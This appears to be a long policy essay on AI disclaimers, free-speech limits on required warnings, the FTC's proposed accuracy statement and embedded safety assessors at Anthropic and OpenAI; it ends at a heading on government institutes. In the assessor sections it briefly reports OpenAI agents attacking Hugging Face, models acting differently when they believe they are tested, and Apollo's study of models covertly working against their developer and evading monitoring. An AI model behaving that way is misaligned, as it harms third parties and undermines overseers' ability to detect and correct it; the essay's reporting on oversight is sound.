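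Sharma and colleagues report that the share of AI responses to medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Even if the other three models had given none, the average would have been about 10%. The rate still declined, but by much less than the 1.05% figure suggests.

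The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. This was defensible because "see your doctor" does not tell the user anything about the model's limits. But a patient with chest pain needs that advice more than a statement about the model. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted both disclaimers and referrals. They put 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms to four models and collected 908 answers. In 97% of the answers, the model told the patient to consult a professional. Grok 3, which had given no disclaimers in the earlier study, gave an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of its answers.

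That is reassuring, although the models may have referred too many people. The raters judged 34% of the questions to be of low urgency, meaning online advice would be enough at first. Most models usually told these patients to see a doctor too, and advice that nearly everyone receives is easy to ignore. However, the models did reserve urgent referrals mainly for the more serious cases, which a fixed notice cannot do.

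Other counts of disclaimers vary too much to support a single rate for "AI." *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, found explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues found almost none in later versions of the model. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. The wording of the question, the version of the model and the definition of a disclaimer probably all affect the result.

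A warning would be most useful if it appeared when an answer was likely to be wrong. For images, Sharma and colleagues found that models with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers. But this compares different models, and a user needs to know which of one model's answers to doubt. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case included a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often they were potentially harmful. Ten cases is a small sample, but in these cases a user would have had no reason to think DeepSeek R1's answers were safer when they lacked a disclaimer.

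### Do notices change what people do?

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best result for a simple notice. The researchers gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and two pictures of jars, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in each jar. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers deliberately made about half of the advice on the logic questions wrong. After the advice, one group saw a reminder to verify the information.

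The researchers looked at cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer, and divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often. On the logic questions the figures were:

| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
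| Notice | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |

People became more skeptical of bad advice without rejecting good advice, which is what a disclaimer ought to achieve. But the change in the ratio had a p-value of 0.04 and was one of 36 comparisons between the control group and the three methods the researchers tried. That raises the same doubt as the subgroups in the Prevagen trial, although Bo and colleagues had registered their analysis in advance. The notice did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars or change how many of the logic questions people finally got right.

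ChatGPT's own notice did worse in a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then received feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis. Some students saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." and others did not. The researchers put their conclusion in the paper's title, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Medical students should be better than most people at checking a diagnosis, so the result is discouraging for other users.

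A more specific warning can change what people think of a chatbot without doing much to protect them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot they had instructed to take the user's side. A control group saw no banner, some participants saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw one warning that it might "validate you even when you are wrong." One version of the warning added a sentence about harm to relationships and wellbeing.

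The researchers measured effects in standard deviations (d), where 0.2 is conventionally small. The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The warning about flattery lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot (d = −0.18) and their willingness to use it again (d = −0.15). But it did not significantly change how right people felt about their own behavior (d = −0.08) or their intention to repair the relationship (d = 0.06). The 95% confidence interval for feeling right ran from −0.19 to +0.03, so the warning may have had a small benefit that the experiment could not detect. Even an effect at the favorable end of that range would have left most participants about as convinced that they were right as before.

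*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, cites Bo and colleagues as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. That description fits the flattery experiment better, because behavior did change in the logic questions, though only modestly and on one task.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people and found no significant effect from moving a disclaimer or printing it in bold. The title's claim that disclaimers create overconfidence is based on a few written comments from people who took the warning as a sign of honesty. People's own reports are evidently a poor way to find out whether a disclaimer works, because when participants saw a text with no disclaimer, they still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the version rated most influential.

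One problem is that a general notice does not identify which answers are wrong, and people do not learn to spot them by experience either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants who got no feedback on the right answers found an AI advisor that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right. Giving people something to check may work better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and Liao (2025) tested 308 people and found that they relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

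### New York's vetoed warning

New York nearly required a notice like the ones these experiments tested. Two legislators introduced a bill to require it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. According to the New York State Senate's summary, the bill would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to display a conspicuous notice "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise" users that the system's outputs may be inaccurate. The legislature passed the bill on March 9, 2026, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reported in *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026).

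Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would have covered artistic work nobody expects to be factual. She also thought the bill might violate constitutional protections for speech. Her first objection is reasonable, since a short story doesn't need a warning that it may be inaccurate, but legislators could fix that by exempting fiction. The bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Clyde Vanel, hopes to agree on a compromise with her next year.

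Trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, although ChatGPT already displays such a notice. One technology trade group, CCIA (2026), warned in its veto request that a duty to "consistently apprise" users might force a voice assistant to play a warning before every response. It also argued that people stop noticing a warning they see too often. The experiments don't show how serious this problem is, because participants saw the notices for only a few questions or one conversation. Bo and colleagues also suspected that their notice's effect would fade. If so, the modest benefit they found is probably close to the most a permanent notice could achieve.

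Some companies put the warning where hardly anyone will see it. Campbell reports that Grok's warning is in its terms of service, not on the screen where people type. Terms of service for AI products also commonly offer the product "as is" and disclaim warranties, such as an implied promise that it is fit for a particular purpose. These clauses are meant to limit what a customer can recover under contract law. They do not inform anyone who has not read them or supply the evidence that Section 5 requires for an advertised claim.

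### A disclaimer on the developer's own claim

The New York notice would have qualified the product rather than the developer's claims about it. It would have appeared on the screen even if the developer had never made a claim about accuracy, and it would not have addressed a statement such as "best aligned" on a launch page. Only a disclaimer attached to a developer's own claim about its model corresponds to the supplement disclaimer, and none of the experiments above tested one. The closest evidence is still the research on supplement labels, where the standard text seems to have little effect on what buyers believe.

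An experiment on AI claims would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people a real claim from a launch page, such as that a model is safer than its predecessor. Some readers would see the claim alone, some would see it with a note that no government agency had evaluated it, and some would see it with a note about the evidence, such as "The developer ran this test itself, on 200 requests." They could then be asked whether a public body had checked the claim and how confident they were that it was true. The researchers should also vary the strength of the evidence, because a useful disclaimer would make people doubt a poorly supported claim more than a well-supported one.

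Wellness chatbots would be a good place to start testing disclaimers, because their sellers make claims that closely resemble those on supplement bottles. The FDA has already stated, in its guidance to companies, that coverage by its policy does not show a product to be safe or effective. Researchers could put that statement next to a claim such as "helps you unwind" and test whether it changes readers' opinions of the app.

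## Pearson v. Shalala and the constitutional limits on claim rules

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop companies from describing their products and its power to make them print a notice. Governor Hochul worried about the second limit when she vetoed New York's AI accuracy warning. Both limits apply even to commercial speech, which proposes or promotes a sale and has less protection than other speech. In Pearson v. Shalala (1999), a federal appeals court applied the First Amendment to the FDA and held that the agency could not refuse four supplement claims for lack of evidence without first considering a disclaimer.

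### The four refused claims

In the D.C. Circuit case *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), supplement marketers Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw led a challenge to the FDA's refusal to allow four health claims. The FDA had refused them because it found no significant scientific agreement behind them. Three of the claims were that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers, fiber the risk of colorectal cancer, and omega-3 fatty acids the risk of coronary heart disease. The fourth was that 0.8 milligrams of folic acid in a supplement prevents neural tube defects more effectively than a lower amount in food.

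The FDA argued that health claims without significant scientific agreement were inherently misleading because they influence shoppers so strongly that few can use their own judgment. The government may ban inherently misleading commercial speech outright. The agency also argued that it had no duty to consider disclaimers even if the claims were only potentially misleading.

The court rejected both arguments. According to the Congressional Research Service, it found the claims potentially misleading because buyers would have trouble checking them and "might actually assume that the government has approved" them. A disclaimer could correct that assumption, so a ban went further than necessary. The FDA could still ban a claim if the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it.

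The FDA asked for a rehearing and complained that the ruling "lowers the bar" for scientific support, according to The Tan Sheet's *Pearson v. Shalala "Lowers The Bar" For Health Claims Reliability*. The court refused, and the agency did not seek Supreme Court review by the deadline, according to The Tan Sheet's *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999).

The FDA then refused the folic acid claim again, even with a disclaimer, because it said the weight of the evidence was against the claim. In 2001 a district court disagreed, holding that a lack of strong evidence for a claim is not evidence against it. When the FDA asked the court to reconsider, the judge wrote in a *Memorandum Opinion* that the request showed the agency's "reluctance to fully comply" with the 1999 decision. The FDA eventually allowed the claim with a disclaimer saying that the agency did not endorse it and that health authorities recommended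 only 0.4 milligrams of folic acid a day.

The weak point in *Pearson* is the court's confidence in disclaimers, since experiments suggest that the standard supplement disclaimer does little to change what buyers believe. But the court was right that buyers can learn more from a claim with an honest account of its evidence than from a label without the claim.

### Disclaimers that grade the evidence

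The FDA responded to *Pearson* by creating qualified health claims, which no statute expressly provides for. A company petitions the agency, which reviews the public evidence. If the FDA finds some credible support, but less than significant scientific agreement, it may send a letter promising not to act against the claim as long as the label carries a disclaimer the agency has chosen.

| Claim | What the label must add |
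|---|---|
| Eating yogurt regularly may reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes | "FDA has concluded there is limited information supporting this claim" |
| Green tea may reduce the risk of breast or prostate cancer | "FDA has concluded that there is very little scientific evidence for this claim" |
| Any structure/function claim on a supplement | The FDA has not evaluated the statement, and the product is not intended to treat or prevent disease |

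A shopper could tell from the first two disclaimers that the yogurt claim has better support than the green tea claim, but not from the third, which is the same for every product.

The green tea wording came from another lawsuit. For breast cancer, the FDA had found one favorable study that nobody had repeated and two stronger studies that found no link. The evidence on prostate cancer was one weak study on each side. Fleminger, a tea company, wanted to print that there was "credible evidence supporting this claim although the evidence is limited." The FDA wanted the label to state that the agency did not agree that green tea may reduce the risk, because there was very little scientific evidence.

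A federal court in Connecticut found the company's version misleading and accepted the phrase "very little scientific evidence." But it rejected the statement that the FDA did not agree, because that effectively canceled the claim. An agency that graded AI developers' safety claims would probably face the same limit. It could require a note that the evidence was weak, but if some credible evidence supported the claim, it would struggle to make a developer print that the agency thought the model was unsafe.

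### Which test applies?

*Pearson* applied the test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about a utility's advertising. For some required disclosures, *Zauderer*, a 1985 case, provides a test that is easier for the government to meet. The lawyer in that case had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs.

| Test | Where courts use it | What the law must satisfy |
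|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most rules that restrict or dictate the content of noncommercial speech | It must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws are |
| *Central Hudson* | Restrictions on commercial speech that is lawful and not misleading | It must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Required disclosures about a company's own product | The disclosure must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the government's interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

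Which test a court applies often decides the case, and that choice has become harder to predict. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy centers to notify women about state services, including abortion. Many of the centers covered by the law opposed abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to this notice, partly because abortion is a controversial subject.

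Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they had no license. The Court rejected the notice, even though it was factual, because California had not shown that women were unaware the centers were unlicensed. The state also required the notice in advertisements, so a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed 29 more words, in as many as 13 languages.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes later rulings on required warnings in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2019 the court upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about radiation guidelines for phones carried in a pocket. Courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. If ordinary scientific disagreement counts as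 controversy, a required warning that a model might cause a catastrophe would be at serious risk of being struck down.

In two 2024 rulings, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to laws requiring technology companies to report on themselves, and blocked the requirements. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but not to give their views on categories chosen by the state. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned required reports on the risks that online services posed to children. The court objected that companies would have had to "opine on" harmful content.

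A case about AI disclosures is now before the same court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the AI company xAI sued to stop it. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. In the passage of his ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. But he thought the case was too different from misleading advertising to apply *Zauderer*, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He warned that xAI might still win.

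On appeal, California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI notes that xAI wants to limit *Zauderer* to preventing deception in advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. The Knight First Amendment Institute exists to defend free speech, yet it sides with California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on its brief in the case.

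### A duty to hold evidence

A duty to substantiate advertised AI claims should mostly survive these tests. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, and sellers mislead customers when they imply they have evidence that they don't have.

The Constitution can still limit how much evidence a regulator requires. From 2003 to 2010, POM Wonderful advertised its pomegranate products with medical studies that supposedly showed benefits for heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Judge Srinivasan (2015) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that many of the advertisements misdescribed the science. The court upheld the FTC's case against the company and let the agency require a randomized trial before any new disease claim. It did not let the FTC require two trials for every such claim, because the agency had not justified always requiring the second.

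A rule requiring a developer to have a suitable test before it advertises a model as safe would therefore be fairly secure against constitutional challenge. A rule requiring five specific tests for every safety claim would be easier to challenge, particularly while experts disagree about which tests are good.

*Pearson* could also make it harder for a regulator to ban weakly supported safety claims. Suppose a developer has run two small weapons tests with reassuring results, and a regulator forbids it to state that its model is below a risk threshold. The developer could argue that disclosing the limited evidence would prevent any deception. A court that followed the folic acid decision would ask whether there was credible evidence for the claim and whether contrary evidence outweighed it. The developer might well win the right to say, "Two small tests suggest that the model is below our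 threshold, but the evidence is limited."

That would be a good outcome because the public would learn how little testing the developer had done, and the developer still could not put an unqualified "below our threshold" claim on a launch page.

A law that asks companies for their test records would be easier to defend in court than one that requires them to write risk assessments, because keeping records does not require a company to make any new statement. The Ninth Circuit objected to the required reports on children even though companies would have given them to the attorney general on request, not published them.

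### When the law depends on the marketing

A rule could also attach different consequences to different claims, as the FDA does when it treats a capsule as a drug because of its label. A New York law that the supplement industry recently challenged works similarly. Since April 2024, it has barred shops from selling minors supplements that companies label, market or otherwise represent for weight loss or muscle building (Barbanel, 2025, *Court Declines to Block New York Supplement Sales Law*).

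New York chose this approach after the governor vetoed an earlier bill to ban dangerous ingredients. She thought the state lacked the resources and expertise to identify them, according to Cozen O'Connor (2026), the law firm representing the Council for Responsible Nutrition. A state that cannot test AI models might be tempted to regulate their marketing for the same reason.

The council called the law a "content-based infringement on speech" in *CRN Petitions U.S. Supreme Court to Review New York Law* (2026). Shapiro and Burrus (2026), in an *Amicus Brief* for the Manhattan Institute, similarly objected that New York regulates only what companies say about supplements, not what is in them. Two bottles of the same powder can have different legal status if only one label mentions muscles, so a company could escape the law by changing its label.

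The federal appeals court in New York was not persuaded, and in November 2025 it refused to block the law while the lawsuit continued. The Supreme Court declined to hear the council's appeal on October 5, 2026, according to the docket for *Council For Responsible Nutrition, Petitioner v. Letitia James* (2026). That refusal does not mean the justices approved of the law, and the lawsuit can go on. Meanwhile, the Center for Science in the Public Interest reports in *Gov. Newsom blocks teen access to harmful supplements* (2026) that California has stopped sales of weight-loss and muscle-building pills to teenagers who lack a prescription.

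The New York case gives some support to a law that treats AI products differently according to their advertised purpose. But the industry's objection would be stronger for AI, because people could still use a chatbot as a therapist even if its developer stopped advertising it as one.

### "No government agency has evaluated this claim"

According to the Congressional Research Service, no manufacturer has ever challenged the FDA's regulation of structure/function claims in federal court on First Amendment grounds. The DSHEA disclaimer's three decades on bottles therefore do not establish that a similar disclaimer for AI would be lawful.

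A short required sentence about government review has a reasonable chance of being upheld under *Zauderer*. It makes no claim about whether AI is dangerous, so it avoids the problem with the glyphosate warning. If it appeared beside an advertised safety claim, it would also help prevent deception, a purpose *Zauderer* covers even on xAI's narrow reading. In that respect it would be easier to defend than AB 2013, which applies whether or not a developer has made a claim about its training data.

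The disclaimer would have to be true, however. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so "no government body has evaluated this model" would be false for that model. "No US agency has evaluated this claim" is safer, because an agency may test a model without endorsing the developer's conclusions. Unlike supplement companies, AI developers would need to be able to correct their disclaimer after a government evaluation. Otherwise, the law could force them to print something untrue.

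The closest precedent is the notice for unlicensed pregnancy centers, which the Supreme Court rejected in *NIFLA* even though it was also a plain statement about missing government approval. Lawmakers would need evidence that readers of a launch page assume a public body has checked it. The court in *Pearson* thought it enough that consumers might assume this, but after *NIFLA* that possibility alone may not be enough. An experiment with real launch pages would therefore have legal as well as scientific value.

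Placement would matter for the same reason. A one-sentence disclaimer beside a safety claim on a web page is a small burden, but repeating it beside every result in a 200-page system card, or making a voice assistant read it aloud, would be closer to the billboard example.

### Is a system card commercial speech?

No court appears to have decided whether a system card is commercial speech. If it is, the government could require evidence for the card's claims, much as it does for advertising. If the card is scientific speech, a rule limiting its conclusions would probably face strict scrutiny.

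The argument for treating a system card as commercial speech starts with *Bolger* (1983), in which a condom maker mailed pamphlets about venereal disease. The Supreme Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech even though they discussed a serious public issue. The company conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to its product, and it had an economic reason to send them. A system card likewise describes a product and appears when the product goes on sale. Developers send customers to it for proof of the claims on the launch page. Bernal's reasoning also supports this view, since a business comparing two models could easily use their system cards to choose between them.

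However, most of a long system card is methods and results, including results that an advertiser would not volunteer. When Anthropic published how often a model acted on the belief that it was in a test, it gave researchers something to study and customers a reason to hesitate. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a company could not sue for false advertising over a scientific article's conclusions on a disputed question if the article described its data and methods accurately and the data were not fraudulent. A developer could argue that its judgment about a weapons threshold is that kind of conclusion.

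The comparison with *ONY* is imperfect because that article appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and its readers could examine how the researchers got their results. Developers publish their own cards and often withhold the details of dangerous tests. The more a developer leaves out, the less its conclusion looks like a contribution to science.

A system card is best treated as both commercial and scientific speech, and courts should look at each statement and how the developer uses it. "Best aligned" on a launch page is commercial speech, while a discussion of why a test may have failed is scientific. A conclusion in the card can become advertising when a salesperson quotes it to a hospital. But a court could find the two kinds of speech too intertwined to separate, and give the whole document full First Amendment protection. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring developers to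 have evidence for any safety claim they use to sell their models, wherever the claim first appeared.

SB 53, which makes large developers publish some of this material, complicates both arguments. A developer could fairly say that it wrote its risk summary because the law required it, not to attract customers. It might then cite *NetChoice* to challenge the requirement, since the state is making it assess a risk. California could answer that the risk comes from the developer's own product, not from other people's speech.

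### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which offers a much broader theory of what AI developers promise. An executive order had directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when state law leads developers to change their models' outputs. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that both sitting commissioners approved the proposal.

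The FTC argues that AI developers' marketing implies a promise of the best possible output, so a developer that secretly steers outputs toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may deceive its users. The theory covers steering to comply with state laws such as Colorado's, which makes companies liable for some discriminatory results. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors caused by the limits of the technology, such as hallucinations, generally do not count as deception.

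A developer could avoid liability by disclosing its objectives, but disclosing them in its terms of service would not be enough. The further the objectives depart from what users expect, the more "persistent and prominent" the disclosure must be.

Sayyed accepts that buried disclaimers do not work, but he finds little evidence for the promise itself. The FTC relied on a figure that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. He points out that this figure measures users' reliance on the answers, not their beliefs about what the developer trained the model to do. The FTC also conceded that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once, often as consumers expect.

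Groups that seldom agree objected to the FTC's policy statement on free speech grounds. The ACLU (2026) compared developers' decisions about what a model should say with a newspaper's editorial choices, and argued that the disclosure standard was so open-ended that the FTC could use it to police those decisions. It distinguished them from the use of AI in hiring or lending, where discrimination is conduct that states may forbid. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the free-market R Street Institute shared the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws but warned that Section 5 is "not a blank check" for policing speech. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the whole statement.

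In a *Public Comment* (2026) for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño attack the comparison with supplements. They call it "absurd" to judge AI accuracy the way the FTC judges medical claims, because randomized trials cannot confirm promises of helpfulness or truth-seeking. That objection is fair for a slogan like "truth-seeking AI companion," but not for "98% accurate," which the FTC could check against a sample of texts. They also list "safe, accurate, and secure" as vague, but a court could reasonably expect Anthropic to have some evidence for those words, even if nobody could reduce them to one number.

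They also point out that Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with safeguards that send some dangerous questions to a weaker model. Under the FTC's theory, a user who wanted the best answer might count as deceived. The FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the Constitution does not protect, but these exemptions might not cover every safeguard in biology. Sayyed adds that deception law provides no basis for exempting undisclosed safety limits but not undisclosed efforts at fairness.

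The required disclosure would be hard to defend under *Zauderer*. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that a company would have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which is a confession of belief rather than a fact about a product. They ask readers to imagine the same demand made of newspapers. A disclaimer about who has evaluated a claim doesn't require a company to confess a belief.

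At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, with no effective date. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final statement would not bind the courts or create new legal duties, though a developer under investigation might feel obliged to follow it.

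The three groups behind the newspaper comparison do support some disclosure. They think the law could require developers to publish short model cards or the standing instructions they give their models, since those instructions already exist and a company would not have to invent an opinion about them. They consider current benchmarks too unreliable for a general duty to publish scores, but think the scores could be used as evidence for claims that developers already choose to make, which would not compel new speech.

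## Outside assessors, audits and approval of AI models

Shoppers learn something from a notice that the FDA has not evaluated a supplement, because the agency does evaluate drugs. Someone who wants better evidence than a herbal sleep aid can offer can buy an FDA-approved sleeping pill. No US agency approves general-purpose AI models, so a notice that no agency had evaluated a developer's claim would be true of nearly every model on sale.

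The notice would also hide large differences in how models were tested. A small developer may have run only a few tests of its own. A nonprofit may have spent months testing another company's model, and a British government institute may have tried to break a third model's safeguards before its release.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model comes too late. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the problem arose much earlier in development. Unlike a supplement that is still being formulated, a misaligned model can do damage inside the company that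 is building it. How much damage it does depends partly on how well the company monitors it.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit "embedded" assessors, outsiders who work inside the company and can see some of its internal systems.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who own no equity in the company they assess.

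Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. METR raises its own money, including about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's August report for METR, was based only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it made no redactions. Under the new terms, METR saw far more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found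 most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to keep rival developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing.

An assessor with deep access can reach a better-informed conclusion, but the public may be less able to check it. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to trust anyone's summary of it.

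The new access has already exposed a gap between a public claim and the evidence behind it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

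Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence was probably an honest best guess, but Anthropic should have included the uncertainty. Similarly, a supplement maker that measured a 1.97% benefit with a wide margin of error should not print "under 2%" without stating that margin.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. Anthropic could truthfully quote that conclusion if it gave the date and the kind of risk. It would also have to mention that METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, because the conclusion alone would be too reassuring. It could not say that METR had found Claude safe, or use the review to support a claim about Fable 5.2, which came out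 in November.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. Two of the assessors, METR and Apollo Research, had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. The table draws on their announcements and OpenAI's, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

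| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Versions of the model from that run, with training, testing and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
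| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, with redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Lessons as the work progresses; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce has published the most complete terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report its requests and OpenAI's decisions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

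The ban on results about internal models is a serious limit. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and if Apollo is right that the worst risks arise there, outsiders most need to hear about those models.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a month. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. That is still more than they would learn from an ordinary system card. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

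Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, as Mowshowitz points out. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer should not count them as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

OpenAI's chief executive promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees without prior approval can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo until OpenAI has been told. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected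 to deepen the relationships. The critics are right that the access falls short of the promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. If OpenAI advertised the November program as giving "employee-like access," that process claim would be false.

For now, OpenAI can truthfully advertise very little beyond the agreements. Transluce's six-week review was due to start only in early December. If its report is favorable, OpenAI could say that Transluce had reviewed a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests and found them sound, but not that anyone had verified that its models are aligned.

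Apollo's assessment could support stronger statements because it starts from specific claims, such as "training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which the assessor tries to verify or falsify what the developer says, much as the FTC does with an advertisement. One of the four claims, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, will be hard to establish because behavioral testing is limited. Apollo might reasonably conclude that it found no attempts in the records it saw.

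*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September also include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. But if OpenAI were advertising the safeguard as robust, under the ordinary substantiation rule it should stop making that claim as soon as it learns that its evidence has failed, even if the assessor's report is not yet public.

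### Government institutes

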